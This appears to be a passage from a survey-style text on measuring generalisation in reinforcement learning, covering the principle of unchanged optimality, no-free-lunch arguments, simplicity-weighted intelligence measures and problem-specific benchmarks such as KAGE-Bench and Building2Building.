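A benchmark designer can avoid this conflict. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes that a benchmark should have at least one policy that is optimal in every training and test environment.

Researchers can take the principle for granted in ordinary image classification. The right label for a picture of a dog does not depend on which dataset the picture came from, so one function can label every picture correctly. The principle also holds when the background textures in CoinRun change, since the best action stays the same. It holds too when an environment is random only in its starting state and the researcher treats each random seed as a separate environment, because a policy that is optimal for every starting state is optimal for every seed.

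The principle can fail when the agent cannot observe some of the physics. In many simulated walking tasks, the agent sees the position and speed of each joint but not the strength of gravity, which it cannot infer from a single moment's readings. A policy without memory must then act the same way under weak and strong gravity, although the best actions differ.

Suppose a long stride earns a return of 10 under weak gravity and 2 under strong gravity, a short stride earns 3 and 9, and a medium stride earns 7 under both. If the two environments are weighted equally, the medium stride has the best average, at 7 against 6 for each of the others, although it isn't the best choice in either environment. Irpan and Song accept that such a compromise may be good enough for someone who wants a robust policy. But they object that the best policy for a small set of training environments may then differ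 from the one the researcher ultimately wants, so the benchmark partly rewards memorisation.

The remedy is to give the agent the information it needs to choose the best action. Adding the hidden parameter to its observations would do this, though Irpan and Song consider it impractical. A policy can instead infer the strength of gravity from its recent history, using either a memory or a separate model that estimates the parameter. Atari agents already use a simple version of this when they receive the last four screens instead of one.

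If a sign in the corridor showed whether the coin or the right-hand end gives the reward, a policy that obeyed it would score 1 in both families, and no other policy could beat it however the families were weighted. Memory would also work if the episode continued after the agent reached the wrong end, because the agent could turn round and try the other one. This would still be zero-shot, since the agent adapts within an episode.

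Training may not find such a policy even though it exists. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, going right earns the reward whichever sign is showing, so the agent gains nothing by learning what the signs mean. Irpan and Song also warn that a policy can maximise return in the training environments without being the best policy everywhere.

Even when the same policy is optimal whatever the weights, the weights can change how imperfect policies rank. If one agent scores 0.9 in family 1 and 0.5 in family 2, while another scores 0.6 and 0.7, the first has the higher average only if family 1's weight, w, is above 0.4.

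### Assumptions that narrow the class

Kirk and colleagues list several assumptions that make generalisation more feasible. The most common is that training and test contexts come from the same distribution, as they do in Procgen. The corridor's test families don't meet this assumption, because if they did, the agent would sometimes have seen the coin on the left during training.

Another assumption is that the environment is a block MDP, in which a small set of hidden states produces a much larger set of possible images, and each image can come from only one hidden state. For example, the same position in a level may appear against a thousand differently coloured backgrounds. An agent that learns to recover the hidden state can ignore the colours. Kirk and colleagues cite a method that does this and generalises better when only irrelevant features change.

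Block structure also excludes the conflict in the corridor, because the same image goes with two different reward rules. Without a sign, someone who assumes block structure can keep family 1 or family 2 but not both, and the assumption does not determine which.

In a factored MDP, the state splits into parts that mostly do not affect each other. Suppose a robot's environment has ten features, such as a wet or dry floor and a light or heavy load, each with two possible values, making 1,024 combinations. If each part of the robot's motion depends on only two features, the agent can learn that part from the four combinations of those two and ignore the other eight features. It may then cope with a combination of all ten that it has never seen. Kirk and colleagues think this kind of structure is promising for zero-shot generalisation, but they mention only early work that uses it.

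These assumptions make a measure easier to interpret. Under block structure, for example, the background is irrelevant, so an agent that does badly when it changes has failed to ignore it. But Kirk and colleagues note that researchers often leave such assumptions unstated when they design benchmarks and methods, which makes it hard to understand why an agent generalised.

### Real problems are not a uniform sample

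The obvious objection to using the no-free-lunch theorem here is that nobody faces all possible problems with equal probability, and almost all of them are noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) cites a result that makes this precise for strings of random bits. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of strings of a given length have a description at least k bits shorter than the string itself, which is about 0.2% for k = 10. The paper's thesis is that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

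Igel and Toussaint show that, for a smaller set of equally likely problems, the theorem's conclusion holds only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that rearranging the values of any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set. In the example with three solutions, a set that contains the function 0, 0, 1 must also contain 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. By their formula, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions meet this condition. With four solutions, the share is below 0.05%. The condition fails even if we assume only that neighbouring solutions never differ by the largest possible amount.

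They also cover the case where some problems are more likely than others. All algorithms then perform equally only if functions with the same values in a different order are equally likely. A randomly chosen distribution meets this condition with probability zero. For example, if the function with values 0, 1, 0 is even slightly more likely than the one with values 0, 0, 1, algorithm a outperforms algorithm b.

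Wolpert agrees that real problems are not uniformly distributed, and stresses that the theorem is not a recommendation to assume that they are. But he points out that knowing this is not enough to choose an algorithm. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems, so the user has to know something about that distribution. If performance is averaged over all possible distributions instead of all possible problems, the algorithms again perform equally well.

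Philosophers disagree about whether the uniform distribution deserves special status. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes Gerhard Schurz's complaint that people who adopt it are "a priori certain that the world is irregular". The paper also raises the more basic challenge of justifying any distribution at all.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

If some problems matter more than others, one can give each a weight and add up an agent's results. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did this for every environment that a computer could simulate. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

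Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

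There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter consider 10 the intelligent choice and want a measure that rewards it.

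They answer the no-free-lunch objection by pointing out that their measure does not use a uniform distribution, so the theorem does not apply to it. They concede that a more general theorem might limit how well any computable agent can score, but they knew of none.

The measure ranks IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue plays superb chess but can do nothing else, and chess is a single, fairly complex environment to which the measure gives little weight. The ranking is reasonable as a comparison of how general the two agents are, but it would be a bad guide for someone who wants to win at chess.

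Universal intelligence is also not a measure of zero-shot generalisation as it stands, because the agent learns inside each environment and all the reward it earns there counts. The same approach could work for zero-shot problems, however. If J_i(A) is the test return of the policy that algorithm A learns in problem i, a general measure would be

score(A) = Σ w_i × J_i(A)

Procgen's average normalised return puts the returns from 16 games on a common scale and weights them equally. It is difficult to justify weights for a much wider class of problems.

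One way to combine results from many environments into a single measure is to weight each environment by its simplicity, as Legg and Hutter do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance in many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor to set the weights.

### How much depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Corridor family 1 may have the shorter description if the reference machine has a short command for "where the coin is", and family 2 may if the machine has one for "the right-hand end" instead. A one-bit difference would make one family's weight twice the other's, and so determine which policy scores higher.

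Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable machines. But complexity is an exponent in the weights, so a 10-bit change in an environment's complexity changes its weight by a factor of 1,024.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how drastically the choice of weights can change an agent's score. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible Υ for a given reference machine but that no computer could run exactly. In one construction, they took AIXI's first action and defined an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to maximum reward forever. They then gave this environment almost all the weight and spread the remainder over all the others. Under these weights, AIXI's score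 falls almost to 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1.

Another construction makes any computable policy look good, even one that does nothing. It puts nearly all the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, and gives no reward once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter can then limit any agent's advantage over the chosen policy to as small a margin as they like.

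Leike and Hutter prove that, in the class of all computable environments, no policy is at least as good as another in every environment and better in some. This comparison therefore can't be used to rank policies without weighting the environments. Wherever two policies first choose different actions, some environment rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. The corridor's two families are a small example.

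These weights are obviously contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but nobody has a definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short program, and that the standard machine can imitate with a short program, but someone still has to choose the standard machine. The first requirement is also weak, because by their calculation a machine biased enough to hold the margin to about 0.001 needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

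Rigged machines show only what is possible. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested a sensible choice of machine. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight commands, to which they added one for random numbers. Each program became an environment, and shorter programs came up more often, so their environments had more weight in the score. They also ran every program with the sign of its rewards flipped, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

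The researchers compared a random agent, an agent that tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard method that estimates the value of each action) and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. With 100,000 steps per environment, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI first. With fewer steps, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order.

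The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols the programs could use or swapped the order of observation and reward. But these were small changes to a single reference machine, and Legg and Veness say that other machines need testing. The ranking also depends on how long the agents have to learn, as the change in MC-AIXI's position shows, and simplicity weights do not determine how long that should be.

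### What only experiments can settle

So a general measure is possible, but mathematics alone does not determine how to weight the problems. If each of two algorithms does better than the other on at least one problem, the choice of weights determines which one scores higher. How much this matters in practice depends on how much better each algorithm does on the problems where it leads.

Suppose that algorithm A scores d₁ points more than B on dry floors and d₂ points fewer on wet ones. If w is the share of dry floors, A has the higher average when

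w > d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

If A is 10 points better on dry floors and 1 point worse on wet ones, it has the higher average score whenever more than about 9% of floors are dry. Most buyers would then choose A, even if they weighted the two floor types differently. If A is instead 10 points worse on wet floors, the choice depends on whether more than half of a buyer's floors are dry.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not establish how large such advantages are on realistic tasks, or how often they point in opposite directions. It also does not show that a method that improves generalisation to new backgrounds will make an agent worse at handling new physics. Kirk and colleagues claim only that such conflicts could occur. The reversals between the two Hoppers and among Procgen games show that rankings do change between tasks, but only for the particular algorithms compared. A new method could still beat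 the old ones on every task that anyone cares about, and it would come first whatever the weights.

Someone with a specific use for an agent may not need to wait for a general answer about which agent is better. They can weight the tests by how often the agent will face each condition. Suppose agent A scores 10 points higher than agent B on dry floors, and B scores 1 point higher than A on wet floors. A is then the better choice for a warehouse where 90% of the floors are dry, and B is the better choice for a fish market where only 5% are dry.

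## How problem-specific benchmarks are built and what they cost

A buyer choosing an agent for a warehouse or a fish market needs to know how each agent does on dry and wet floors separately, which an average over all floors doesn't show. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers concentrate on benchmarks for specific problems and judge agents on each one by test return, as in supervised learning. Their examples are visual distractions, randomness in the environment, rare rewards and tasks that are hard to explore. They keep the generalisation gap as a secondary measure.

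In their terms, a benchmark combines an environment with an evaluation protocol, which specifies the training contexts, the test contexts and how much training the agent gets. One environment can therefore be used in many benchmarks.

### Why a seed cannot isolate the cause of a failure

When a Procgen agent fails on a new level, the cause could be the layout, the positions of objects or the look of the level, because a new seed changes them all at once. Finding the cause would require labelling the generated levels or taking the generator apart. Setting one feature to a chosen value would take still more work.

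If a benchmark lets researchers control levels only through seeds, they can choose only how many levels the agent trains on: one, a small set, or all but a few held back for testing. Holding back a few levels tests for little more than memorisation. Kirk and colleagues still think this test should be the minimum standard for all reinforcement learning, because researchers usually tested agents in their training environment.

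The number of training levels is a useful measure of what Kirk and colleagues call context efficiency, which is how well an agent generalises from a limited number of contexts. In CoinRun, for example, the smaller network needed 8,000 training levels to do about as well on new levels as the deeper one did with 1,000. Someone who has to build training levels by hand can use that eightfold difference more easily than either network's generalisation gap.

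In a controllable environment, the researcher sets each factor directly. But setting every detail by hand makes it hard to get much variety in layouts, so Kirk and colleagues favour combining direct control with a generator. In the 3D game Obstacle Tower, a generator builds the layouts while the researcher controls the visual features. In MiniHack, a toolkit for dungeon levels, the researcher describes as much of a level as they like and a generator fills in the rest.

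Existing benchmarks cover some kinds of change much better than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state, such as the layout, and 29 vary the appearance. Only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. One varies only the dynamics, and none varies only the reward. Recolouring or rearranging a level is easier than building adjustable physics, and an agent whose reward changes needs some way of knowing its new goal.

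### Friction, gravity and three kinds of test

Kirk and colleagues explain the possible protocols using an agent that trains under different values of friction and gravity. In some training contexts, friction is between 0.5 and 1 and gravity is fixed at 1. In the others, gravity is between 0.5 and 1 and friction is fixed at 1. The agent experiences low friction and low gravity, but never both together.

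| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation: within the training contexts |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Combinatorial interpolation: each value seen, but not together |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation: friction outside the trained range |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation: both outside the trained range |

An agent that handles low friction and low gravity separately, but fails when they occur together, has trouble combining what it has learned. If it copes with the combination but fails at a friction of 0.2, the problem is the range of friction values it can handle.

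The category names are not precise enough to define a test, so a benchmark should list its test values. Kirk and colleagues give two examples of combinatorial interpolation and also describe it as the region enclosed by straight lines between training contexts, but neither example lies inside that region. Friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5 everywhere in the region, and to less than 1.5 in both examples.

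The difficulty of a test also depends on the type of factor. Some factors have a natural order, such as friction or the number of objects, while others do not, such as colour schemes. Kirk and colleagues expect tests on values between the trained ones of an ordered factor to be easiest. They expect new combinations involving an unordered factor to be harder, values beyond the trained range of an ordered factor to be harder still, and unseen values of an unordered factor to be hardest. They see no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate correctly, and think extrapolation will require prior knowledge, built-in assumptions or adaptation during the episode.

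Testing each kind of change separately gives a profile of scores. Here are two invented agents:

| Test | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Within the training contexts | 9 | 7 |
| New combinations | 8 | 7 |
| Outside the trained range | 3 | 6 |
| Mean | 6.7 | 6.7 |

E and F have equal means, but E is the better choice for a controlled factory and F for a place where conditions may become extreme. The gap is also more informative in a profile, because each drop has a known cause. E loses one point to new combinations and six to values outside the range.

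### KAGE-Bench: changing one visual feature at a time

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built KAGE-Bench, a benchmark of this kind for changes in appearance. The environment is a side-scrolling platform game with 93 adjustable parameters. The agent sees a 128 by 128 pixel image and can move left, move right and jump. It receives reward for reaching new ground and small penalties for jumping, standing still and taking time. An episode succeeds if the agent travels 490 units; a perfect run covers about 500.

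The benchmark has 34 pairs of configurations, one for training and one for testing. The physics and rewards are the same in both, and the researchers aimed to change exactly one visual parameter per pair. (In one pair, a teal circle becomes a pink line, which changes both shape and colour.)

This design makes it possible to say exactly what a drop in return means. Let O_ξ(o | s) be the probability that the game shows image o in state s under visual configuration ξ. If a policy π has no memory, the probability that it takes action a in state s is

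π_ξ(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) × O_ξ(o | s)

where the sum runs over all images. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that running π under configuration ξ gives the same return as running π_ξ in the underlying game. Suppose an agent standing at the edge of a gap jumps with probability 0.9 when the background is black and 0.2 when it is purple. Changing the background then has the same effect as replacing the agent with one that jumps only 20% of the time. Harder jumps or different rewards cannot explain the drop, because there are none.

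The researchers trained PPO ten times on each pair, for 25 million steps per run, and regularly tested it under both configurations. They recorded each run's best score under each configuration. The table gives the average scores, with drops as a share of the average training score.

| What changes | Pairs | Success, training | Success, test | Drop in success | Drop in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
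| Colour filters, noise and similar | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Colour of the layout | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Look of the agent's character | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% | 2.4% |

The choice of measure greatly affects the result here. When the researchers removed all colour from the screen, success fell from 100% to 2%, but the average distance fell only from 499 to 436 because most agents still ran and jumped well enough to get most of the way.

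Even these six averages combine very different results. The average drop across the ten background pairs is 53.3%, but five pairs have drops above 90% and the other five have drops below 20%, so the average mostly reflects how many easy pairs the researchers included. Among the distracting objects, 27 kinds of animated character made no difference to success, while seven shapes identical to the agent's own caused a drop of 92%.

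Two of the background pairs use the same test colours (purple, lime and indigo). Agents trained only on black succeeded 1% of the time, while those trained on red, green and blue succeeded 65% of the time, so training on a few more contexts can help a lot.

The success rates also need a baseline. A policy that always presses right and jump, without looking at the screen, succeeds 59% of the time. Its return is about −5,000, far below that of any trained agent, because the reward penalises its constant jumping. So a 60% success rate with a changed character is hardly evidence of skill by itself, and Cherepanov and colleagues advise reading success together with return.

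Taking the best score from each run overstates the test performance a user could expect, because the user cannot choose a checkpoint by its performance in conditions that have not occurred yet. The best training and test scores may also come from different checkpoints, so the difference between them may not describe any single policy. Cherepanov and colleagues used the best scores to estimate the best transfer an algorithm can achieve.

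They also tried several robustness methods on the hardest pairs. Covering random patches of the training images with colour improved results on seven of eight pairs. Success among seven lookalike shapes rose from 6% to 34%, but with all hues reversed it rose only from 1% to 3%. Randomly cropping and resizing the images, which teaches an agent to ignore position, stopped PPO from learning the game at all, probably because the agent needs exact screen positions to time its jumps.

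### Heating and cooling unfamiliar buildings

A platform game is a convenient test, but few people need an agent that plays one. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, chose a practical job: controlling the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of buildings, which use roughly a third of the world's energy. They generated 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 for each of six types, from single-family houses with two controls to medium-sized offices with 36. Every five simulated minutes, the agent receives

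reward = −(average squared distance from the target temperature) − w × (energy used / typical energy use)

where w sets how much saving energy matters. The benchmark separates four kinds of change:

- the goal, such as a new target temperature or a different w;
- the dynamics, such as another climate, size or level of insulation;
- the controls, so that the agent operates more or fewer devices than in training;
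- the type of building, which can change both the sensors and the controls.

An agent's score is its return divided by that of a reactive controller, which follows fixed rules like those used in many real buildings. Returns are negative, so lower scores are better, and an agent that scores below 1 has beaten the controller. Ratios caused problems in Procgen because its zero was arbitrary, but here, when w is 0, a return of zero means that every room is always at its target temperature. A ratio can still exaggerate small differences. If the controller is typically 0.1 degrees off target and the agent 0.3 degrees off, the agent scores about 9, even though the building's occupants wouldn't notice the difference.

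To test generalisation to new dynamics, Taboga and colleagues compared three kinds of PPO agent on 100 houses in winter. The first kind trained on many other houses. The second did the same but also received facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction. The third was a specialist, trained on the same house it was tested in, which shows what PPO can achieve without generalising. The specialists had the best median score by a wide margin, and the general agents that received facts about the house did better than those that did not. Both kinds of general agent kept most houses near the target temperature but failed badly in a few. The median scores do not reflect these failures, which would matter to a building manager.

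Despite the specialists' advantage, PPO often did worse than the reactive controller in a separate experiment, where it was trained on each of eight houses to hold a constant temperature. It beat the reactive controller in all eight houses in one season (a median score of 0.09) and in none of them in the other (3.23). Given the same goal in eight shops, it lost in all of them in both seasons. The comparison is slightly unfair to PPO, since Taboga and colleagues tuned the reactive controllers on the test buildings. Even so, we can infer little about summer from the winter experiment on 100 houses.

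They also trained one network on four types of building at once, using a design that accepts different numbers of sensors and controls. It beat the reactive controller in some of the 20 new buildings they tested it on. They have not yet reported transfer results for new goals or new controls.

### A measure made for one family of tasks

KAGE-Bench and Building2Building use ordinary scores on specialised tests. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) specialises the measure as well. In one of its task sequences, a car must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and the start and goal both move one unit to the left with each new task.

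They measure progress with a certificate, a function C(s, i) that assigns a number to each state s in task i. On a set of demonstrations it must meet four conditions:

1. C is never negative in a safe state.
2. C falls by more than a fixed amount ε at every step until the car reaches the goal.
3. C is higher at the end of each task than at the start of the next.
4. C is negative in every unsafe state.

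If a demonstration starts at C = 10 and ε is 0.5, the car must reach the goal within 20 steps, since C would otherwise drop below zero. It also cannot hit the obstacle, because C would be negative there.

The researchers trained a neural network to approximate such a function from demonstrations of the first four or five tasks. They then ran agents on six or fifteen later tasks and measured the share of steps on which they broke a condition. Agents that broke the conditions less often solved more of the unseen tasks. In some tasks with obstacles, even agents designed to generalise broke the conditions on over 90% of steps.

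Part of this agreement comes from the counting rule, because every step after a collision counts as a violation. The method still requires running agents on unseen tasks, and anyone who does that can count successes instead. Unlike a success count, the method shows where in an episode the agent stopped making progress, which helps find the fault.

The mathematical guarantee covers only the demonstrations. On later tasks, the network that approximates C must generalise to task numbers it has never seen. It may also penalise an agent for taking a good route that does not appear in the demonstrations. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs high-quality demonstrations that represent the wider family of tasks.

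### Fragmentation and selective reporting

If every team builds its own benchmark, nobody can compare results. Taboga and colleagues say this already happens in research on transfer between very different environments, where many researchers build a custom test to suit one method.

A long list of separate tests also makes it easy to report only the good results. With 34 independent pairs and no correction for their number, a new method no better than an old one has about a 58% chance of looking significantly better on at least one pair. Researchers should correct for the number of pairs and report the results for all of them. Kirk and colleagues also ask researchers to state exactly which protocol they used and to prefer a standard one where it exists.

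A shared benchmark does not guarantee comparable results either. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Pablo Samuel Castro of Google DeepMind points out that two popular libraries end an Atari episode by default when the player loses a life, while two others end it only when the game is over. This choice can change scores a lot. Castro also finds that the ranking of DQN and a later method, Rainbow, can change with the subset of Atari games. The paper recommends keeping training and evaluation environments separate and analysing each game individually instead of relying on an aggregate score.

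Castro is wary of new benchmarks for single abilities, because the designers may build their own expectations into them. Castro prefers to extend familiar benchmarks such as Atari. Professional designers made the Atari games for people to enjoy, and many of the games have difficulty settings that researchers can use to study generalisation.

KAGE-Bench uses 34 pairs chosen after a trial with the same PPO network that it then evaluates, so its results partly reflect that network's weaknesses. The selection kept easy pairs as well as hard ones, and the paper warns that other agents may find different changes difficult.

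### Overfitting to a narrow test

Once researchers know that a benchmark changes the background, they can design a method that does nothing but ignore backgrounds. Such a method is useful to someone whose backgrounds will change, but describing it as better generalisation overall would be misleading.

It is worse if the method works only for the benchmark's particular backgrounds. Kirk and colleagues warn that testing on a single context may produce algorithms that overfit to it, and many KAGE-Bench pairs have just one test configuration, such as a purple background. A controllable environment makes new test values easy to create, so an organiser could publish the kind of change being tested, keep the exact colours secret and replace them every year. Procgen's unlimited seeds similarly protect against memorised levels, but not against a method that suits only its 16 games.

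### Knowing what will vary

A problem-specific benchmark is useful only if someone can predict what will change in deployment. A company that makes self-driving cars can easily predict that the weather, light and road surface will vary. But sometimes nobody thinks of the important difference. In the indoor navigation study by Kadian and colleagues, simulated robots slid along walls while real ones stopped, and a benchmark with separate tests for lighting, furniture and floor plans would not have revealed this difference.

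Kirk and colleagues argue that how well an algorithm generalises probably depends on the type of environment, so a proper evaluation requires a careful description of the deployment conditions. Evaluators still need this knowledge when they use a single broad benchmark, but whoever wrote the generator decides what varies. Mixed environments offer some protection against overlooked factors, since the generated part may include changes that nobody planned to test. Only a trial in the real setting can catch a factor that the simulator leaves out.

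### What a reliable comparison costs

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, estimated how many training runs it takes to rank algorithms reliably. They ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic environments and treated the results as ground truth. They then simulated thousands of ordinary studies by drawing small samples from these runs and checked how often the studies' 95% confidence intervals were wrong.

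They concluded that researchers should not trust the usual intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and environment. Even with 100 runs, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly spans 0 to 1, too wide to separate similar algorithms. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more if the environments were weighted so that no algorithm could rank first just because the weights favoured it. Many well-known papers use one, three or five runs, so reliable intervals would require at least 20 to 50 times as much computation.

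Running separate benchmarks multiplies the compute needed. KAGE-Bench's 340 training runs took about 500 GPU-hours, even though its game runs unusually fast. Evaluating one algorithm with 100 runs per pair instead of ten would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, or about 1,200 using only the eight hardest pairs.

Not every question needs so many runs, however. For a standard comparison of two averages, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

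runs per algorithm ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

The standard deviation of success between runs is about 0.32 in many KAGE-Bench pairs. At that level, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take about 650 runs per algorithm, while detecting a difference of 50 points would take about seven. Ten runs are therefore enough to show that a switch from black to purple sharply lowers a PPO agent's success, but far too few to rank two good methods that differ slightly.

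Jordan and colleagues' more basic objection is that benchmarks show which algorithm did well but not why. They surveyed 144 experimental papers from a leading conference in 2022 and found that 91% compared performance on benchmarks, while only 35% included an experiment on how an algorithm works. They call such experiments scientific testing and want them to become a primary method.

One study compared ways of making an agent explore a small grid of four rooms, with a modest reward nearby and a larger one further away. Besides the return, it measured how close the agent's policy was to optimal from every square. Starting episodes in rarely visited squares improved the policy across the whole grid, but no method came close to optimal everywhere, which the return from the usual starting square would not have shown.

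Castro likewise wants researchers to test hypotheses instead of claiming that one algorithm is superior, for example by asking what the games where a method helps have in common. Controllable benchmarks suit such tests. For instance, cropping fails in KAGE-Bench, which suggests a hypothesis about screen positions that a researcher could test by changing how the camera follows the agent. Jordan and colleagues would still run a benchmark afterwards to check that an idea works outside a controlled experiment. They would accept looser standards for this check because it would support weaker claims.
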